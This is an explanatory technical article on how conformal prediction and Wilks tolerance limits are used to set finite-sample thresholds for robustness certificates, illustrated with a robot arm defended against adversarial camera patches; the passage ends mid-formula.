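# Calibrated thresholds for robustness certificates: finite-sample coverage from worst-case episode scores

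## What is certified, and what a calibrated threshold promises

A robustness certificate is a proof, issued for a particular decision or run, that a stated property holds under every disturbance in a stated class. For a machine that acts in the world, the disturbance might be a misleading sticker in front of its camera or an error in its model of its surroundings, and the property might be that its movements stay close to what they would have been without the disturbance. For many certificates, the controller computes a number during the run and compares it with a threshold. The proof covers the runs that pass this test, but it does not determine where to set the threshold. A badly chosen threshold can make a sound certificate useless, either because ordinary runs hardly ever pass or because almost any run does.

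Calibration means choosing the threshold from data. An engineer records some ordinary, undisturbed runs, reduces each to one worst-case score, and sets the threshold near the top of the sorted scores, so that a new ordinary run passes with a probability chosen in advance. The guarantee holds for the finite number of runs recorded and requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed. The method belongs to a family of statistical techniques called conformal prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) develops the theory from first principles.

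### A robot arm and a patch

Suppose a robot arm on a workbench has one camera facing the bench and another on its wrist, and someone has typed the instruction "put the mug on the tray". The arm's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and returns robot actions. Developers usually make one by further training a model that already handles images and text.

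At intervals, the controller sends this model the current images, the instruction and the arm's joint readings. Each such request is a policy query, and the model returns an action chunk, which is a short sequence of actions. In the robot policy that *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses to design an attack, a chunk holds 32 actions of seven numbers each. A controller may carry out only the first few actions of a chunk before it queries again, and by then the arm has moved and the camera images have changed. An episode (also called a rollout, trajectory or scenario) is one complete run from start to finish. It usually contains many queries, and the inputs to later queries depend on what the arm did after earlier ones.

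Now suppose somebody leaves a card on the bench printed with an adversarial patch, a pattern that an attacker has computed to mislead a model that sees it. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) showed in simulation and on real robots that a single static patch can make a task fail, even when the attacker designed it after watching only the opening of the run.

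An empirical defence against patches has withstood the attacks its designers tried, whereas a certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attacker in a stated threat model, which describes what the attacker can and cannot do. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), a certified defence for image classifiers, assumes an attacker who knows the defence fully and has complete control over the pixels, but only inside a restricted region that may lie anywhere in the image. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adopts much the same threat model for robot arms. The patch may show anything and may move between queries, but the proof covers only patches that fit inside a square of known size in each camera view.

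Both proofs work by covering things up. The controller blanks out part of the image with a mask, queries the model again, and repeats this with masks in other places. Whoever designs the set of masks makes sure that at least one of them hides any permitted patch completely. The image under that mask contains no trace of the attack, so the model's answer to it is the answer it would have given had there been no attacker. Nobody knows which mask this is. But an answer that agrees with the answers under all of the masks must agree with the untouched one as well, whichever it happens to be. (The robot certificate applies its masks in pairs, which complicates the bookkeeping but not the idea.)

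### Why the test needs a tolerance

For an image classifier, agreement can mean that the label is the same under every mask, such as "dog". An action chunk is a table of real numbers, and two chunks that would both put the mug on the tray will hardly ever match exactly. A mask hides some of the bench along with any patch, which is enough to change the chunk slightly. Some policies, including the one in Liu and colleagues' attack, also start each answer from random noise, so even two queries with identical images can return slightly different movements. A test that required exact equality would therefore fail almost every run, whether or not it was attacked.

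So the test measures the distance between two chunks and counts them as consistent if that distance is within a tolerance. The certificate then establishes that the actions are within the tolerance rather than identical. This is a weaker guarantee, and how much weaker depends entirely on the size of the tolerance.

Each query has a smallest tolerance at which it would pass. Suppose an episode has four queries, which need tolerances of 0.7, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The episode passes only if every query passes, so the smallest threshold at which it passes is the largest of the four, 1.2. This is its worst-case episode score. At a threshold of 1.0, the episode would fail because of its second query alone. In the actual certificate, each query's tolerance is a minimum of maxima over masks, but the episode score means the same thing.

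An engineer who picks a threshold of 1.0 because it seems reasonable after a look at a few scores doesn't know how often a run with no patch will score higher. It could be one run in fifty or more than half of them, and the engineer would find out only after deployment. Raising the threshold until the complaints stop can make the certificate uninformative, though still true, because at a high enough threshold any two chunks count as consistent. Lu and colleagues calibrate the threshold for this reason. Clean episodes differ in their starting positions, the layout of the objects and the path the arm takes, and the score varies with all of these.

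The data used to set a threshold must be about the right unit, which here is the whole episode. Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, describe an empirical defence that compares the arm's position according to its joint sensors with its position according to the model's visual features. They set the alarm threshold on clean images with random noise patches added, keeping false alarms below 5 percent of images. This is a sensible way to tune a detector for single camera frames, but it doesn't fix a false-alarm rate for whole episodes. In episodes of twenty frames, a 5 percent rate per frame could mean that only 5 percent of clean episodes raise an alarm, if the false alarms are all concentrated in the same episodes, or about 64 percent, if they occur independently.

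### What calibration promises

Calibration episodes are held-out episodes used only to set the threshold. For the arm, they might be 99 runs of the mug task with no patch on the bench, none of which the developers used to train the model or design the score.

The miscoverage level, written α, is the allowed probability that a new episode's score exceeds the threshold. With α = 0.05, the engineer accepts that up to one clean run in twenty will fail the test. Some papers write δ or ε for the same quantity. Clean coverage is the probability that a new episode without an attack scores at or below the threshold, here at least 95 percent. With 99 calibration episodes, the engineer sorts their scores and takes the 95th smallest as the threshold. A short counting argument about ranks proves that this gives the required coverage for any policy and any distribution of scores. The guarantee still holds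 for a poor policy whose outputs vary widely under masking, but its high scores lead to a high threshold and therefore a loose certificate.

The counting argument needs one assumption, that the calibration episodes and the new one are exchangeable. This means that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution, so their order carries no information. A hundred runs are exchangeable if someone places the mug at random within the same area each time, but not if someone knocks the camera just before the last run. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but independence isn't required. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable even though each card affects which cards can come next.

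The 95 percent is a marginal probability, averaged over the draws of both the calibration episodes and the new one. If a thousand workshops each recorded 99 clean episodes, set their own thresholds and then ran the arm once more, on average at least 950 of those final runs would pass. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, likewise interpret the guarantee for a robot as holding on average over runs, not for an individual run.

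Conditional coverage is the coverage when something is held fixed, such as the calibration set or the kind of episode. A single workshop would like to fix the calibration set, since it has only one. If its 99 recordings happened to be easy, its threshold is too low, and it will fail more than one clean run in twenty for as long as it keeps that threshold. Coverage can also vary by kind of episode. If half the jobs involve mugs and half involve drinking glasses, coverage of 99 percent on mugs and 91 percent on glasses still averages 95 percent. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that marginal coverage rules out neither situation. The engineer can partly remedy the problem of an unlucky calibration set by using independent runs and a somewhat higher threshold, which gives the desired coverage for all but a small, chosen fraction of calibration sets.

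### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Once the arm has a calibrated test, someone may report that it is "95 percent certified". The phrase could mean any of three claims, each with a different justification.

The 95 percent figure refers to clean coverage, the claim that a new episode without an attack will probably pass. This claim rests on the calibration episodes and on exchangeability. An episode with a patch on the bench does not come from the same source as the calibration episodes, so calibration gives no probability that it will pass. An attacker may well be able to make it fail.

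The consistency certificate applies to an episode that passed. It guarantees that, at every query, the actions the arm carried out were within the tolerance of an answer the model would give with the patch masked out, for any patch the threat model admits. The comparison uses the positions the arm actually reached, not the path it would have followed without a patch. This guarantee follows from the masks and is not probabilistic. It would hold equally with a threshold picked by hand, because calibration affects only how often clean runs pass and how wide the tolerance is. A smaller α raises the threshold, so more clean runs pass, but each pass guarantees agreement only within a wider tolerance.

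The third claim, that the task succeeded or that the system stayed safe, is the one most people care about, and neither of the other two implies it. If the model mistakes the bin for the tray under every mask, its answers will be consistent and the arm will still drop the mug in the bin. A run can also succeed without being safe, as when the mug reaches the tray but the arm knocks over a glass on the way. A run can even fail the test at a single query and still complete the task. Lu and colleagues therefore record task success and certification separately. They derive success from certification only under the extra assumption that every run whose actions stay this close to the attack-erased answers completes the task. That assumption concerns the policy, the task and the environment, and the test does not check it while the arm is moving.

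The miscoverage level is the chance that a clean run fails the test. Working out the chance that a failed run was clean also requires knowing how common attacks are. If one run in a thousand has a patch in view and 5 percent of clean runs fail, about fifty clean runs fail for every attacked run. Nearly all failures are then false alarms, so a failed test is not strong evidence of an attack.

### Two jobs for a threshold

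For the arm, the calibrated number is an acceptance threshold, used to decide whether a run passes the test. If it is too low, good runs fail. The same calibration can also produce an error margin, a bound on prediction error that the controller relies on, and the controller may be unsafe if that bound is too low. Lindemann and colleagues give the example of a robot that must come within 0.6 units of a target whose position it knows only from a noisy sensor. They calibrate a bound on the sensor's error and have the robot steer to within 0.6 minus that bound of the sensed position. Whenever the bound holds, the robot ends up within 0.6 units of the target.

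## Tolerance limits and split conformal prediction, 1941 to 2018

### Wilks's tolerance limits

Setting a limit from sorted data, without assuming the shape of the distribution, began in factory inspection. Walter Shewhart, who had founded statistical quality control at Bell Laboratories, wanted to make guarantees about mass-produced lots of parts. In 1941 the statistician Samuel Wilks provided a method, called tolerance limits. An inspector measures a sample of parts, sorts the measurements, and uses one or two of them as limits. With a stated confidence, the limits enclose at least a stated share of all future parts.

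The simplest case uses only the largest measurement. Suppose the parts are independent draws from one continuous distribution, and let t be the value that 95 percent of all parts stay below. The largest of n measurements covers less than 95 percent of parts only if all n are below t, which has probability 0.95ⁿ. This is about 0.0510 for n = 58 and 0.0485 for n = 59. So 59 is the smallest sample whose maximum covers at least 95 percent of future parts with at least 95 percent confidence, whatever the shape of the distribution.

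The coverage percentage is the share of future parts below the limit, and the confidence percentage is the probability that the inspector draws a sample for which the coverage claim is true.

Reactor safety analysts still run an accident simulation 59 times with randomly drawn inputs, take the worst temperature from each run, and report the highest of these as their bound. *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools*, an article from Sandia National Laboratories, attributes the method's popularity in the nuclear industry to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation. However, the bound is usually too high. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, compared it with a known 95th percentile of 1.645 and obtained 2.313, about 41 percent too high. Some overshoot is unavoidable. For the maximum to fall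 below the 95th percentile in only one set of runs in twenty, it has to cover well over 95 percent of outcomes in a typical set. On average it covers 59/60, or 98.3 percent.

Wilks's result also applies to limits other than the maximum. The share of the population between any two of the sorted measurements follows a beta distribution whose parameters depend only on the sample size and on which two measurements the inspector picked. Murphy (1948), in *Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits*, turned this into charts for samples of up to 500, so that engineers could look up the coverage they could claim. Abraham Wald had already extended the method to several measurements at once, and John Tukey to regions of any shape. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, traces this work to modern machine learning.

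### What conformal prediction added

Wilks's limits bound the next measurement when nothing else is known about it. In machine learning, a model usually predicts the unknown quantity from a known input. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik proposed the first version of conformal prediction in 1998. Gammerman and Vovk published the form in common use with Craig Saunders a year later.

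A model might predict, from a photograph of the bench, how many seconds the arm will need for the mug task. In full conformal prediction, the analyst tests each possible answer. To test "14 seconds", the analyst adds the new photograph to the data with that label, trains the model on everything, and computes the prediction error for every example, including the new one. If the new example's error is in the top fraction α, the analyst rejects 14 seconds. The answers that aren't rejected form the prediction set. When the analyst tests the true answer, the new example has the same standing as all the others, so the true answer is rejected with probability at most α. This guarantee holds for any model that treats its training examples symmetrically, however badly it predicts, but the analyst must retrain the model for every possible answer.

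Harris Papadopoulos, Vovk and colleagues removed this expense in 2002 by dividing the data in two. They called the result an inductive confidence machine. It later became known as inductive conformal prediction, and most authors now call it split conformal prediction. The analyst trains the model once on the first part, then computes a score for each example in the second part, the calibration set. Since the model is fixed by then, each score depends only on its own example. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, shows how close this brings the method to its ancestor: it amounts to applying Wilks's limits to the calibration scores, after training. (His scores measure how well an example fits, so he places the limit at the low end.)

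Splitting wastes some data because no example is used both to train the model and to set the limit. But as Hulsman points out, the training data need not come from the same distribution as the calibration data. This matters for a robot because its developers may have trained its policy on recordings from quite different robot arms.

A threshold for worst-case episode scores is simpler than a prediction set because each episode has a single score and no label to predict. The only unknown is how high the next score will be. As in split conformal prediction, the policy and the score must be fixed before the calibration episodes are examined, and the proof requires only exchangeability, whereas Wilks assumed independence.

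### The proof by ranks

Write S₁, …, Sₙ for the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ for the score of the new episode. Choose a miscoverage level α and compute

k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The threshold q is the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores. The claim is that Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q with probability at least 1−α.

Suppose first that no two scores are equal, and let R be the rank of the new score among all n+1 scores. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank, so R takes each of the values 1, 2, …, n+1 with probability 1/(n+1). This is the only step of the proof that uses an assumption about where the data came from.

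The new episode passes exactly when R ≤ k. If its score is below q, at most k−1 calibration scores are smaller, so its rank is at most k. If its score is above q, then q and the k−1 scores below q are all smaller, so its rank is at least k+1. Of the n+1 equally likely ranks, k lead to a pass, and so

P(Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q) = k/(n+1).

Because k is at least (n+1)(1−α), this probability is at least 1−α. Rounding up adds less than 1 to k, so the probability is also less than 1−α + 1/(n+1). With 99 episodes and α = 0.05, k is 95 and coverage is exactly 95 percent. With 50 episodes, (n+1)(1−α) is 48.45, which rounds up to 49, and coverage is 49/51, or about 96.1 percent.

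With 20 calibration episodes, a new score can fall into any of 21 positions. If the threshold is the 19th smallest score, only 19 of those positions lead to a pass, so coverage is about 90.5 percent. An engineer who forgets to count the new score might expect 95 percent, since 19 is 95 percent of 20. Lindemann and colleagues correct for this by adding an infinite score to the calibration scores, in place of the unknown new one, and taking the ordinary 1−α quantile of all n+1 values.

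The lower bound still holds when scores are tied. If tied scores are put in random order, the rank R is again uniform. Whenever the new score is strictly above q, at least k calibration scores are strictly smaller than it, so R is at least k+1 however the ties are broken. A failure is therefore no more likely than without ties, and coverage is at least k/(n+1).

The upper bound requires scores without ties. If every episode has the same score, every new episode passes, whatever α the engineer chose. Heavily tied scores occur in practice. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) asks an AI system the same question several times, ranks its distinct answers by frequency, and uses the position of the first acceptable answer as the score. For a good system, nearly all the scores are 1. If 97 percent of questions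 have a score of 1 and the calibrated threshold is 1, coverage is 97 percent even though the target was 95 percent.

In 2018 Jing Lei and colleagues published both bounds in a paper on regression, under the name split conformal prediction. Together the bounds imply that, without ties, average coverage exceeds its target by less than 1/(n+1). Split conformal predictors are still inadmissible if the data are independent draws from one distribution, a stronger assumption than exchangeability. This means that some other method is never worse and sometimes better. *Inductive randomness predictors* (2025) leaves open whether any such replacement would be clearly more useful.

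### How many episodes are enough

The formula for k can give n+1, but n scores have no (n+1)-th smallest score. In the version that adds an infinite score, the threshold is then infinite. The coverage guarantee holds, but the test is useless because every episode passes.

A finite threshold requires k ≤ n, which means (n+1)(1−α) ≤ n. Rearranged, this is (n+1)α ≥ 1, or

n ≥ (1−α)/α.

This is because even the largest calibration score leaves one of the n+1 possible ranks for a new score uncovered, so no finite threshold that depends only on ranks can reduce the chance of failure below 1/(n+1). The table compares these minimum values of n with those from Wilks's rule, which gives the smallest n for which (1−α)ⁿ is at most 0.05.

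| Miscoverage level α | Fewest episodes for coverage 1−α on average | Fewest episodes for coverage 1−α with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 299 |
| 0.0001 | 9,999 | 29,956 |

For small α, confidence requires about three times as many episodes, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. Both columns require many episodes when the failure rate is very small. To promise that at most one clean run in ten thousand will exceed the threshold, a developer must record about ten thousand runs or assume something about the tail of the score distribution that the data cannot confirm.

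These are the smallest numbers of episodes that give a finite threshold, and with so few episodes the threshold is the largest score seen, so one unusual calibration run can make it very large. With 19 episodes and α = 0.05, one run in which the camera briefly lost focus would set the tolerance for every later run. With 199 episodes, the threshold is the 190th smallest score, and nine such runs could score above it without affecting it.

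### What one calibration set delivers

The rank argument gives coverage averaged over calibration sets, but an engineer has only one set and wants to know the coverage of its threshold. For independent scores from a continuous distribution, that coverage follows Wilks's beta law.

Let F(s) be the probability that a clean episode scores at most s. Once the engineer has set the threshold q, its true coverage is F(q), which is fixed but unknown. Replacing each calibration score S with F(S) gives independent draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1 and preserves their order. So the true coverage of the k-th smallest score has the same distribution as the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers, which is Beta(k, n+1−k). Its mean is k/(n+1), the same figure that the rank argument gave, but the beta distribution also describes how much the true coverage varies around that mean.

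Take n = 41, the number of calibration episodes in a power-grid study of 2026, with α = 0.05. Then (n+1)(1−α) is 39.9, so k = 40 and true coverage follows Beta(40, 2). The mean is 40/42, or 0.952. The probability of a threshold with true coverage below 90 percent comes from a simple count. For that to happen, at most one of the 41 scores can lie in the top tenth of the distribution. The probability is

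0.9⁴¹ + 41 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.074.

So about 7 percent of engineers who follow the procedure correctly will get a threshold that rejects more than one clean run in ten, which is more than twice the rate they asked for. About 39 percent will have true coverage below 95 percent. An engineer cannot tell from the 41 scores whether their threshold's coverage falls short.

More episodes narrow the spread of true coverage. With 99 episodes and α = 0.05, the chance of true coverage below 90 percent drops to about 2.5 percent. With 999, the standard deviation of coverage is about 0.7 percentage points, so coverage below 90 percent practically never happens. The chance of coverage below 95 percent stays close to one half, however, because the distribution remains centered near 95 percent as it narrows.

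Mouzouni ran into this when reporting how often an AI system's most frequent answer is acceptable. The conformal estimate from a single calibration set was above the true rate in 40 to 47 percent of cases, with 82 calibration questions and with 500. He therefore reports a separate lower bound that holds with 95 percent confidence, and across his experiments it is 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points below the estimate. An experiment on spam filtering by Vovk gives a feel for the variation. With separate calibration for spam and for genuine email, and a permitted error rate of 5 percent, eight runs with different random seeds had test error rates between 3.4 and 6.5 percent. The average was 5.11 percent. (Some of that spread comes from the finite test set.)

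Checking the two kinds of coverage takes different experiments. For the average guarantee, Lindemann and colleagues draw a fresh calibration set and a single new run, note whether the run's score is below the threshold, and repeat. In their example of a robot with a noisy position sensor, 500 repetitions with a target of 95 percent gave 96.3, 94.7 and 95.7 percent for calibration sets of 100, 500 and 1,000. Chance would produce differences of this size in 500 trials. To check the beta law, they test each calibrated threshold on many new runs and plot one coverage figure per calibration set. An evaluation that calibrates once and then tests many episodes yields only one point of that plot, so the theory may still be correct even if the measured coverage is 92 percent.

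The beta law has stricter conditions than the average guarantee. Hulsman proves that ties can only make low coverage less likely than the beta formula implies, but dependence between episodes is a problem. Suppose the lighting varies from day to day, and all the calibration episodes and the new one are recorded on the same day. The scores may well be exchangeable, in which case the average guarantee holds for a new episode from that day. But the 41 episodes carry less information than 41 independent ones, and the 7 percent figure no longer applies.

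### Asking for confidence as well

An engineer who finds 7 percent too risky can choose a higher threshold, one with a two-number guarantee like Wilks's. With probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set, the threshold's true coverage is at least 1−α. Here δ is the permitted chance of drawing a calibration set whose threshold falls short of that coverage. Statisticians call this kind of guarantee calibration-conditional coverage, or a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee.

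The simple version runs the same procedure with a smaller miscoverage level,

ᾱ = α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

in place of α. The derivation goes back to counting. A clean episode lands in the top fraction α of the score distribution with probability α, so about αn calibration scores should be there. The k-th smallest score falls short of coverage 1−α only if n−k or fewer of them are. With the corrected level, n−k is at most ᾱn, so the count would have to fall below its expected value by at least n√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its mean, limits the probability of such a shortfall to δ.

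Vovk proved this rule and a sharper one that replaces Hoeffding's inequality with a direct calculation of the binomial probability. The sharper rule picks the lowest rank at which the chance of an unlucky set is no more than δ. With 1,000 episodes and both α and δ at 0.05, the ordinary conformal rule uses the 951st smallest score, the binomial rule the 962nd, and the Hoeffding rule the 990th. The gap is wider for small samples. The binomial rule needs at least 59 episodes, and at 59 it is the same as Wilks's. The Hoeffding rule needs 639, since ᾱ is otherwise negative or too small to give a finite threshold. With 41 episodes, neither rule can give 95 percent coverage with 95 percent confidence. At that confidence, the largest of the 41 scores gives 93 percent coverage, and the 40th gives just under 89 percent.

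The Hoeffding version is convenient inside a longer proof because it is a formula. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way for controllers that must respect safety or stability constraints, and takes k = ⌈(1−ᾱ)n⌉, with n where the rank argument has n+1. Using n is valid here because the count above concerns only the n calibration scores. An engineer with a few dozen or a few hundred episodes and a computer has little reason to prefer the Hoeffding version to the binomial rule.

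The two kinds of guarantee can be converted into each other. Any limit with 95 percent coverage at 95 percent confidence has average coverage of at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent, even if unlucky samples cover nothing. This bound is far too pessimistic for limits based on ranks. The maximum of 59 runs, for example, has average coverage of 98.3 percent. With the same 59 episodes, the ordinary conformal rule at α = 0.05 sets the threshold at the 57th smallest score. Its coverage averages 95 percent but falls below 95 percent for about 43 percent of calibration sets, compared with just under 5 percent for the maximum. For an acceptance threshold, the lower value may be the better choice, because it makes every certificate tighter and an unlucky calibration set only causes more false rejections. The case for the stricter rule is much stronger for an error margin, because an unlucky set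 means that the bound the controller relies on fails more often than planned.

Extra confidence about the calibration set does not even out coverage between different kinds of episode. To do that, Vovk proposes calibrating each category separately. For the arm, this would mean one threshold for mugs and another for drinking glasses, each with at least 19 episodes of its own at α = 0.05. This stops working when the categories become too fine. For a prediction problem with a continuous input, Vovk shows that any method with guaranteed coverage at every input value, for every possible distribution, must give infinitely wide predictions most of the time.

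### Scenario optimisation

Control engineers derived nearly the same formulas for a different problem, scenario optimisation. In this problem, a design must satisfy a constraint under uncertain conditions, as when a controller must work for unknown loads. The designer samples N sets of conditions, finds the design that minimises a given objective while satisfying the constraint in all of them, and asks how likely that design is to violate the constraint under new conditions.

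Calibrating a threshold is the simplest scenario optimization problem. The designer seeks the smallest number that is at least as large as the score of each of n calibration episodes. The solution is the largest score, which is Wilks's limit. If the designer may discard the n−k most demanding constraints, the solution is the k-th smallest score, which is the conformal threshold. *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification* (2026) notes that the probability of violation has a beta distribution of the same form in scenario optimization and conformal prediction.

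*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) explains the connection with a version of the rank argument. In a convex problem with d adjustable quantities, at most d of the sampled constraints hold the solution in place, and the others could be removed without changing it. In the fully supported case, the number is always exactly d. If one new sample is added to the N old ones, it violates the old solution only if it is one of the d constraints that hold the new solution in place. All N+1 samples are equally likely to be among those d, so the average probability of violation is d/(N+1). *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) observes that this average requires only exchangeability, like the average guarantee for a conformal threshold.

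The bound on violation probability grows with d, the number of quantities adjusted on the sample. With 99 episodes, a threshold at the largest score has an average violation probability of 1 percent. Adjusting ten quantities on the same episodes, in a fully supported convex problem, would raise this to 10 percent. The bound is useless for a neural network with millions of parameters. Split conformal prediction avoids the problem by calibrating a single number on separate data after the design is finished. Lindemann and colleagues describe methods that combine scenario optimisation with split conformal prediction by optimising a design on one sample and calibrating the result on another. Experiments suggest that these need fewer samples than scenario optimisation, but the designer learns only after the second sample whether the design satisfies its constraint as often as required.

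## One score per episode, 2021 to 2024

The rank argument needs one number from each calibration run and one from the new run. A run of the mug task with 50 policy queries gives 50 numbers, but the 4,950 numbers from 99 such runs cannot be used as separate calibration scores, because the steps of a run are not exchangeable. Their order matters. For example, a forecast of a pedestrian's position is usually worse two seconds ahead than a quarter of a second ahead. Neighbouring steps also resemble each other, since they share the lighting, the bench layout and the arm's recent movements.

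Suppose, as an extreme case, that the lighting alone determines the score, so all 50 steps of a run have the same score. With α = 0.05, a finite threshold requires at least 19 scores. An engineer who counts each step as a score has enough after one run, and the threshold is that run's score. The next run, under different lighting, is as likely to score above the threshold as below it, so coverage is 50 percent instead of 95 percent.

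Whole runs can be exchangeable no matter how strongly the steps within them depend on each other. Brodeur, Charest and Archambault (2026) make the same distinction for radiotherapy in *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction*, where they calibrate a neural network that predicts the radiation dose in each voxel (a small cube) of a patient's scan. They treat patients, but not voxels, as exchangeable, and point out that the guarantee no longer applies if an analyst pools the voxels of all patients.

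### A threshold for each step

In *Conformal Time-series Forecasting*, Stankeviciute, Alaa and van der Schaar (2021) extended split conformal prediction to neural networks that forecast several steps ahead. Each complete series counts as one example. For each forecast step, the analyst calibrates a separate threshold on the errors at that step from all the calibration series. The errors used for each threshold come from different series, so the rank argument applies to them.

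The whole run is covered only if all of these thresholds hold. By the union bound, the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities. For a run of T steps, the analyst therefore calibrates each step at a miscoverage level of α/T, which keeps the sum at or below α.

With 50 steps and α = 0.05, the level for each step is 0.001. A finite threshold then requires at least (1 − 0.001)/0.001 = 999 runs, and with exactly 999 runs, each threshold is the largest error seen at its step. A method that gives each run a single score needs only 19 runs, however many steps a run has.

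The thresholds are also usually higher than they need to be, because a run that goes badly at one step tends to go badly at the next. If failures at different steps were independent, 50 thresholds with a failure rate of 0.001 each would cover 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95.1 percent of runs, almost exactly the 95 percent target. But if the same 0.1 percent of runs caused all the failures, coverage would be 99.9 percent, and the error bounds would be wider than the target requires.

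### One maximum for the whole run

The alternative is to calibrate the worst-case episode score, here the largest error in the episode. One threshold then covers every step at once, so dividing α by T is unnecessary.

A plain maximum has a drawback when errors grow over time. Suppose a forecast is typically off by 2 cm at the first step and by 20 cm at the last. The last steps will nearly always supply the maximum, and a threshold of 60 cm that suits them is thirty times the typical error at the first step. The remedy is to divide each error by the typical error sₜ for its step before taking the maximum:

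R = max(R₁/s₁, …, R_T/s_T).

If the calibrated threshold for R is 3, the error bound is 3sₜ at each step, which is 6 cm at the first step and 60 cm at the last. *TRACE-CRC* (2026), a method for forecasting the state of a radio channel, works this way. It also sorts forecasts into an easier and a harder group and calibrates a separate threshold for each.

Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, choose the scales by optimisation. They multiply each step's error by a weight, require the weights to sum to one, and search for the weights that minimise the 1−α quantile of the maximum weighted error. They fit the weights on some of the calibration runs and set the threshold on the rest. The split is necessary because the search makes the scores of the runs it uses unusually low, so a new run is no longer exchangeable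 with them.

They compared the two methods at a target coverage of 95 percent. For simulated pedestrians, a network predicted 20 positions over the next 2.5 seconds. Averaged over 100 random splits of the data, the per-step thresholds at α/T covered 99.45 percent of whole runs, while the weighted maximum covered 95.58 percent with much smaller regions. For the altitude of a simulated F-16 fighter jet, predicted 25 steps ahead, the figures were 99.3 and 95.3 percent. The reduction in region size was greater for the pedestrians, probably because their errors had longer tails. With 20 steps, the per-step method uses the 99.75th percentile of the errors at each step, which in a long-tailed distribution is far above the 95th.

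Runs used to choose the weights cannot also be used to set the threshold. In the F-16 study, using 400 of the 1,000 runs to choose the weights, rather than 100, made the regions slightly narrower, but the standard deviation of coverage rose from about 0.77 to 0.95 percentage points.

Scaling by the system's state can work better than scaling by time. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a camera-based position estimate, which may be poor at high speed because of motion blur, whenever in the run that happens. The method divides the possible states into M regions, takes each run's largest error within each region, and calibrates a threshold per region at α/M. It needs a union bound again, but over a handful of regions instead of all the time steps. With five regions and α =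 0.05, calibration requires at least 99 runs. On a standard test problem, in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, the method gave much tighter predictions of where the car could end up than bounds that vary over time.

### Turning a requirement into a score

A maximum is the right score when every step must stay within the threshold. Other requirements need other scores, but the translation is mechanical. Take a violation score, in which high numbers are bad, and ask for the smallest q at which the requirement holds:

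- "For all t, vₜ ≤ q" holds exactly when the maximum of the vₜ is at most q.
- "There exists a t with vₜ ≤ q" holds exactly when the minimum of the vₜ is at most q.

A requirement with several quantifiers becomes nested maxima and minima in the same order. For example, the score for robot actions that appeared in August 2026 is a maximum of minima of maxima. Each run still gets one number, so the rank argument applies unchanged.

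The order of the quantifiers can change the score a lot. Suppose two cameras locate the mug at two moments. The first camera is off by 1 cm and then by 5 cm, and the second by 5 cm and then by 1 cm. "At every moment, some camera is within q" has a score of 1 cm, because a different camera can be within q each time. "Some single camera is within q at every moment" has a score of 5 cm, because each camera is off by 5 cm at one of the moments. If an engineer swaps the two requirements in the code, the calibration will still be valid, but for the wrong requirement.

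The translation works only if raising q makes every part of the requirement easier to meet. A "not" in front of a condition reverses the effect, so the engineer first has to rewrite the requirement without the "not", for example by replacing "never close to the glass" with "always at least some distance from the glass".

Control engineers more often use a satisfaction score, in which high numbers are good and zero separates success from failure. Changing the sign of the scores swaps maximum and minimum, so "for all" becomes a minimum and "there exists" becomes a maximum.

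### Temporal logic

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a limit. They can be combined using "and", "or" and "not", and operators such as "always" and "eventually", which apply over a stated time interval. A run's satisfaction score is called its robustness. For a basic statement, robustness is the distance between the quantity and the limit, with a positive sign if the quantity is on the required side and a negative sign if it is not. "And" and "always" take the minimum of the scores they combine, "or" and "eventually" take the maximum, and "not" changes the sign. If the robustness of the whole formula is positive, the run satisfies the requirement.

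Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, use this score to predict, partway through a run, whether the run will meet its requirement. In their first example, an F-16 must stay above 750 metres for the next 200 time steps. The robustness is the lowest altitude over those steps minus 750, so a run that dips to 790 metres scores 40 and one that dips to 700 scores −50. A second example, a simulated car in a long bend, has a nested requirement. From ten seconds into the run, whenever the car is more than 1.25 from the centre of its lane, a phase of five seconds within 1.25 must begin in the next five seconds. If cₜ is the distance from the centre at time t, the robustness is

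minₜ max{1.25 − cₜ, maxₛ minᵣ (1.25 − cᵣ)},

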